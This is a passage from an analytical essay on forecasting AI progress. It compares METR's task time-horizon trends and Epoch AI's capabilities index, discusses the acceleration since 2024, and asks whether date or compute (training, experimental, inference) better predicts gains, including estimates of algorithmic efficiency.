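Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for it, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and equals one-half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success when $t = h$. METR calls $h$ the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

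The horizon of the best models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

We can test that rate on later models. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025, and 164 days later OpenAI released GPT-5. The old trend implies a horizon for GPT-5 of $60 \times 2^{164/207}$, or 104 minutes.

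| Model | Release date | Horizon projected from the old trend | Measured horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

Both measured horizons are about twice as long as projected. The projections fall just outside the intervals around the measurements, and the starting value of 60 minutes also has a wide interval, from 32 to 106 minutes. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated across models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model.

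The change of tasks explains part of the gap. On the old tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, which gives projections of 97 minutes for GPT-5 and 140 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 138 and 289, so the projection was only 30% too low for GPT-5 but still about 50% too low for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR also corrected its estimates in March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The old trend implies only 3.2 hours for that model. If the correction lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 by the same percentage, its horizon would be about 265 minutes, still well above 150 minutes.

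METR's January 2026 table shows why the projections fell short. The doubling time is 196.5 days over the full series, close to the original estimate, but only 88.6 days since 2024. The horizon therefore grew about 3.6-fold a year over the full series and 17-fold a year from 2024. This difference was already present on the old tasks, where the doubling time from 2024 was 108.9 days. The new tasks widened it by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for recent models.

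METR's tasks may soon be too easy to test either rate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post in which a METR employee called their own month-old forecasts much too conservative, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Metavert reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, about the most the tasks can measure.

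### The same break in a broader index

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit the models' actual results. Two models that never took the same test can be scored on the same scale, as long as other models took both tests. The calculation uses neither dates nor compute, so a steady trend in the index does not result from assuming one.

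Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that acceleration at 90% and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

A forecast that missed the break would have been much too low. GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in April 2024, at 127.6. Adding 8 points a year gives about 145 for June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The difference is more than a year of progress at the later pace.

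A time trend that starts after the break has been much more accurate. Epoch AI estimated the rate of 15 points a year from data that ended in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 155.1. Extending that rate by six months gives 162.5, which matches Claude Fable 5's score. One accurate forecast over six months is limited evidence, although the estimate did not use the score it predicted.

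Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the break more thoroughly. It fits eight curves to the early part of each of four measures and checks how well they predict the results of later models. On the capabilities index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and one for all other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the test gives good evidence of acceleration but does not establish a growth rate.

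The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change. But the other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have trained their models heavily. AI progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check.

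Analyses can also find breaks that are not there. When Ho and colleagues simulated records in which progress never accelerated, their method still detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration starting in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. METR's data make it less likely that this was a false alarm, but they are not fully independent evidence because both measures cover many of the same models and skills.

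### What a break in a time trend can show

The 2024 acceleration is good evidence against one constant rate of progress from 2019 to 2026. It does not show that compute would have predicted progress better than date, because that would require growth in compute to have also sped up in 2024, by about the right amount. If a new training method caused the acceleration, a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute every later model used would also have missed it.

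Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the faster trend, but their dates do not fit perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. Several models without reasoning ability are already on the faster line. However, the exact date of a break is uncertain with so few models, and Epoch AI's method puts the break in METR's data seven months later.

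Another explanation is a temporary surge in one kind of compute. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. If a company's total compute grows fourfold in a year and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%, its compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. That growth cannot continue for long, because the share cannot exceed 100%. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. The capabilities index showed no such slowdown by June 2026.

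How far ahead to extend the new trend depends on what caused the acceleration. If the cause was a one-off shift in spending, the rate of 88.6 days is temporary, and a forecast for 2030 should use something closer to the old rate. If it was a lasting change in method, the old rate no longer applies. Forecasters cannot determine the cause from the dates of past models.

### Why training compute is too narrow

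Compute might help, but forecasters need to specify which compute they mean. Most published estimates cover training compute, the calculations in the training run that produces a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 4.1-fold a year for a wider set of notable models.

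Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released five months earlier. Yet in the index scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-5 has 150.0 points and GPT-4.5 has 137.6. That gap of about 12 points is most of a year's progress. A forecaster who used training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to score lower than GPT-4.5.

Training compute fails as a predictor in that case, but compute also contributes to AI in other ways. Developers use experimental compute for trial runs that help them find better methods, which improve the final model without adding to its training compute. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute. A company could therefore cut the training compute for its next model while using far more compute for research overall.

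Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out many steps for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues report an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the compute for a model's initial training, but with substantially higher running costs. On a chart of scores against training compute, the gain appears as an unexplained jump.

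GPT-5 could therefore be consistent with an index that combined all these inputs. But there is no agreed way to combine them, because an extra calculation may have a different effect in training, in an experiment or in answering a question. If forecasters choose the weights after seeing which models did well, the index will easily fit past results, so a good fit will be little evidence for it.

### Forecasts for slower compute growth

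Whitfill and colleagues offer one way to combine training and experimental compute. They assume that the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

If better algorithms double $A$, a model gains as much as it would from twice the training compute. Writing $g$ for the yearly growth of a variable's logarithm, this gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

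where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. As with the model of chip research, the growth of $A$ settles at a rate proportional to the growth of the effort, which here is experimental compute $E$:

$$g_A = \theta\,g_E$$

If training and experimental compute both grow at rate $g$, the horizon grows at rate $\gamma(1 + \theta)\,g$, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

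The estimate of $\gamma$ comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models in one family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in size and training compute, so date and algorithms cannot explain the differences between them. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the log of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the log of compute, with a slope of 0.454. For most of these models, the horizon was inferred from benchmark scores instead of measured. The trend also flattened somewhat for the largest models, so more compute may bring smaller gains in future.

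They have much less evidence for $\theta$, and take a value of about 0.95 from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. With these two values, a doubling time of 207 days corresponds to fourfold growth in compute each year, which is close to the estimates for training compute. The following table shows what would happen if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, depending on what drives the algorithms:

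| Assumption | Doubling time after the slowdown | Growth of the horizon over five years |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon depends only on the date | 207 days | about 450-fold |
| Training compute matters, but algorithms improve with the date | 278 days | about 95-fold |
| Algorithms also depend on experimental compute | 414 days | about 21-fold |

All three rows fit the past equally well. Comparing models within a family gives good reason to reject the first row, because it shows that training compute matters even when the date is the same. This comparison cannot distinguish between the other two rows, because every model in a family uses the same algorithms.

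Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. With a stricter standard of 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Allowing for the flattening at the top lengthens the delays further, so that a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

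This is a conditional forecast, like one from Wright's law, and it uses the same arithmetic as Sahal's identity. The forecast divides the past growth of the horizon by the past growth of OpenAI's research compute, then multiplies the result by the expected growth of compute. Any two quantities that grew exponentially would give such a ratio, so the good fit to the past adds little support for the forecast.

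The acceleration since 2024 is a more serious problem, because the derivation assumes that the horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. With the same values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$, a doubling time of 88.6 days would require compute to grow about 25-fold a year. OpenAI's total research compute appears to have grown at a roughly steady and much lower rate over the period. So the simple compute index would not have predicted the acceleration either, unless inference compute or a shift towards reinforcement learning accounts for it.

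The model also assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers changes the result little. If their number keeps growing while compute growth halves, the growth of the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could make much more difference, because a company could run many of them at once and progress might speed up without faster growth in compute. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. It also quotes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right, it is another reason not to assume a constant rate, but more compute may also have contributed to the doubling.

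### Separating algorithms from compute

Some progress needs no extra compute, because developers find ways to get the same performance from less. If this happened at a steady rate regardless of spending, forecasts should use elapsed time as well as compute. The rate is hard to measure because the best algorithms and the largest training runs tend to appear at the same time.

In July 2024 Meta released three Llama 3.1 models trained on the same text. They have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the largest took about 50 times as much training compute as the smallest. From smallest to largest, they score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 in Epoch AI's index data. Since the date and the training method are the same, the 13.6-point difference measures the effect of using about 50 times as much compute.

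Ho and colleagues applied this idea to three Llama families. They wrote a model's capability $S$ as

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

where $k$ is the effect of compute and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms. The average value of $k$ was 0.168. On their original scale, which has much larger units than the published index, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it supplied $0.168 \times \ln 4.5$, or 0.25. The remaining 0.30 a year is the rise in $b$, and it means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

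That factor is very uncertain. Estimates from individual model families, including their margins of error, range from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The central estimate is 20 for the Llama 3.1 family but only 4 for Llama 2, because compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of their improvement is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not find a reason for the difference. Using time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues got a central estimate of 3.5-fold a year, with an interval of roughly 2 to 37.

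In both calculations, algorithmic progress is the improvement that compute does not explain, much as the time trend in the wartime regressions was what remained after accounting for experience. It can include better training data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Neither calculation shows that this progress would continue if compute stopped growing, although it is convenient to call it progress with time.

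### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models, but acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an influential earlier estimate, had allowed the proportion to vary with model size in some of its equations and judged the variation negligible.

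Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by training models themselves. They took a small modern language model, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The earlier estimate was that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

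The largest gain came from the Transformer, which replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. The next-largest gain, 3.7-fold, came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, and it also depends on scale. Together, the two gains account for 88% of the improvement the researchers could explain, measured in logarithms.

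Such gains can look like steady progress over time. Suppose researchers invent a design that is 10 times as efficient as the old one at today's scale, and its advantage doubles whenever compute grows fourfold. If developers increase compute fourfold every year, the new design will be 20 times as efficient as the old one after one year, 40 times after two and 80 times after three. On a chart against the date, algorithms appear to become twice as efficient each year, although nobody has invented anything since the first design. The advantage stops growing if compute stops growing.

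The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that activate only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63% rate will expect new discoveries that the record does not show.

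A developer whose training runs stayed very small, at $10^{16}$ calculations, might have gained only about 20-fold from algorithms over the period, compared with 3,360-fold for one who kept up with the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that compute may explain most of the apparent trend with time.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is suggestive but indirect. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated from about $10^{16}$ calculations to $10^{22}$, so a small error in a slope could change the result a lot. When they varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. To convert compute into dates,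 they assumed that compute grew steadily, by 4.1-fold a year, so their chart cannot show whether date or compute predicts better.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual formula, capability equals algorithms times compute, is wrong. As an extreme alternative, it considers

$$S = \min(A, C) \times C$$

If $A$ is 100 and $C$ is 10, in arbitrary units, then capability is 100. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would add nothing until compute increased, whereas under the usual formula it would raise capability tenfold.

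But the paper gives a reason to doubt that algorithmic progress would stall without more compute. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute budgets had been flat, they might have looked for and found methods that improve models of a fixed size. In that case, researchers could achieve more with constant compute than the record suggests, and the slowdown in the last row of the table would be too severe. Past data can't show whether this is true, because compute at the leading companies has never stopped growing for long enough.

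### Data for a direct comparison

None of these studies uses a hindcast to compare how well date and compute predict progress. All eight curves in Epoch AI's test of the 2024 acceleration use only the date, and Whitfill and colleagues forecast from compute without comparing their errors with those of a time trend. A fair hindcast would base the compute forecast only on the compute that forecasters could have expected at the time.

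Nobody outside the companies can run such a test on the newest models, because there seem to be no published estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, which outsiders can use but not download. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Figures for experimental compute are scarcer still. Estimates for open models are a poor substitute, because developers of open models may face different limits and can learn from the closed models ahead of them.
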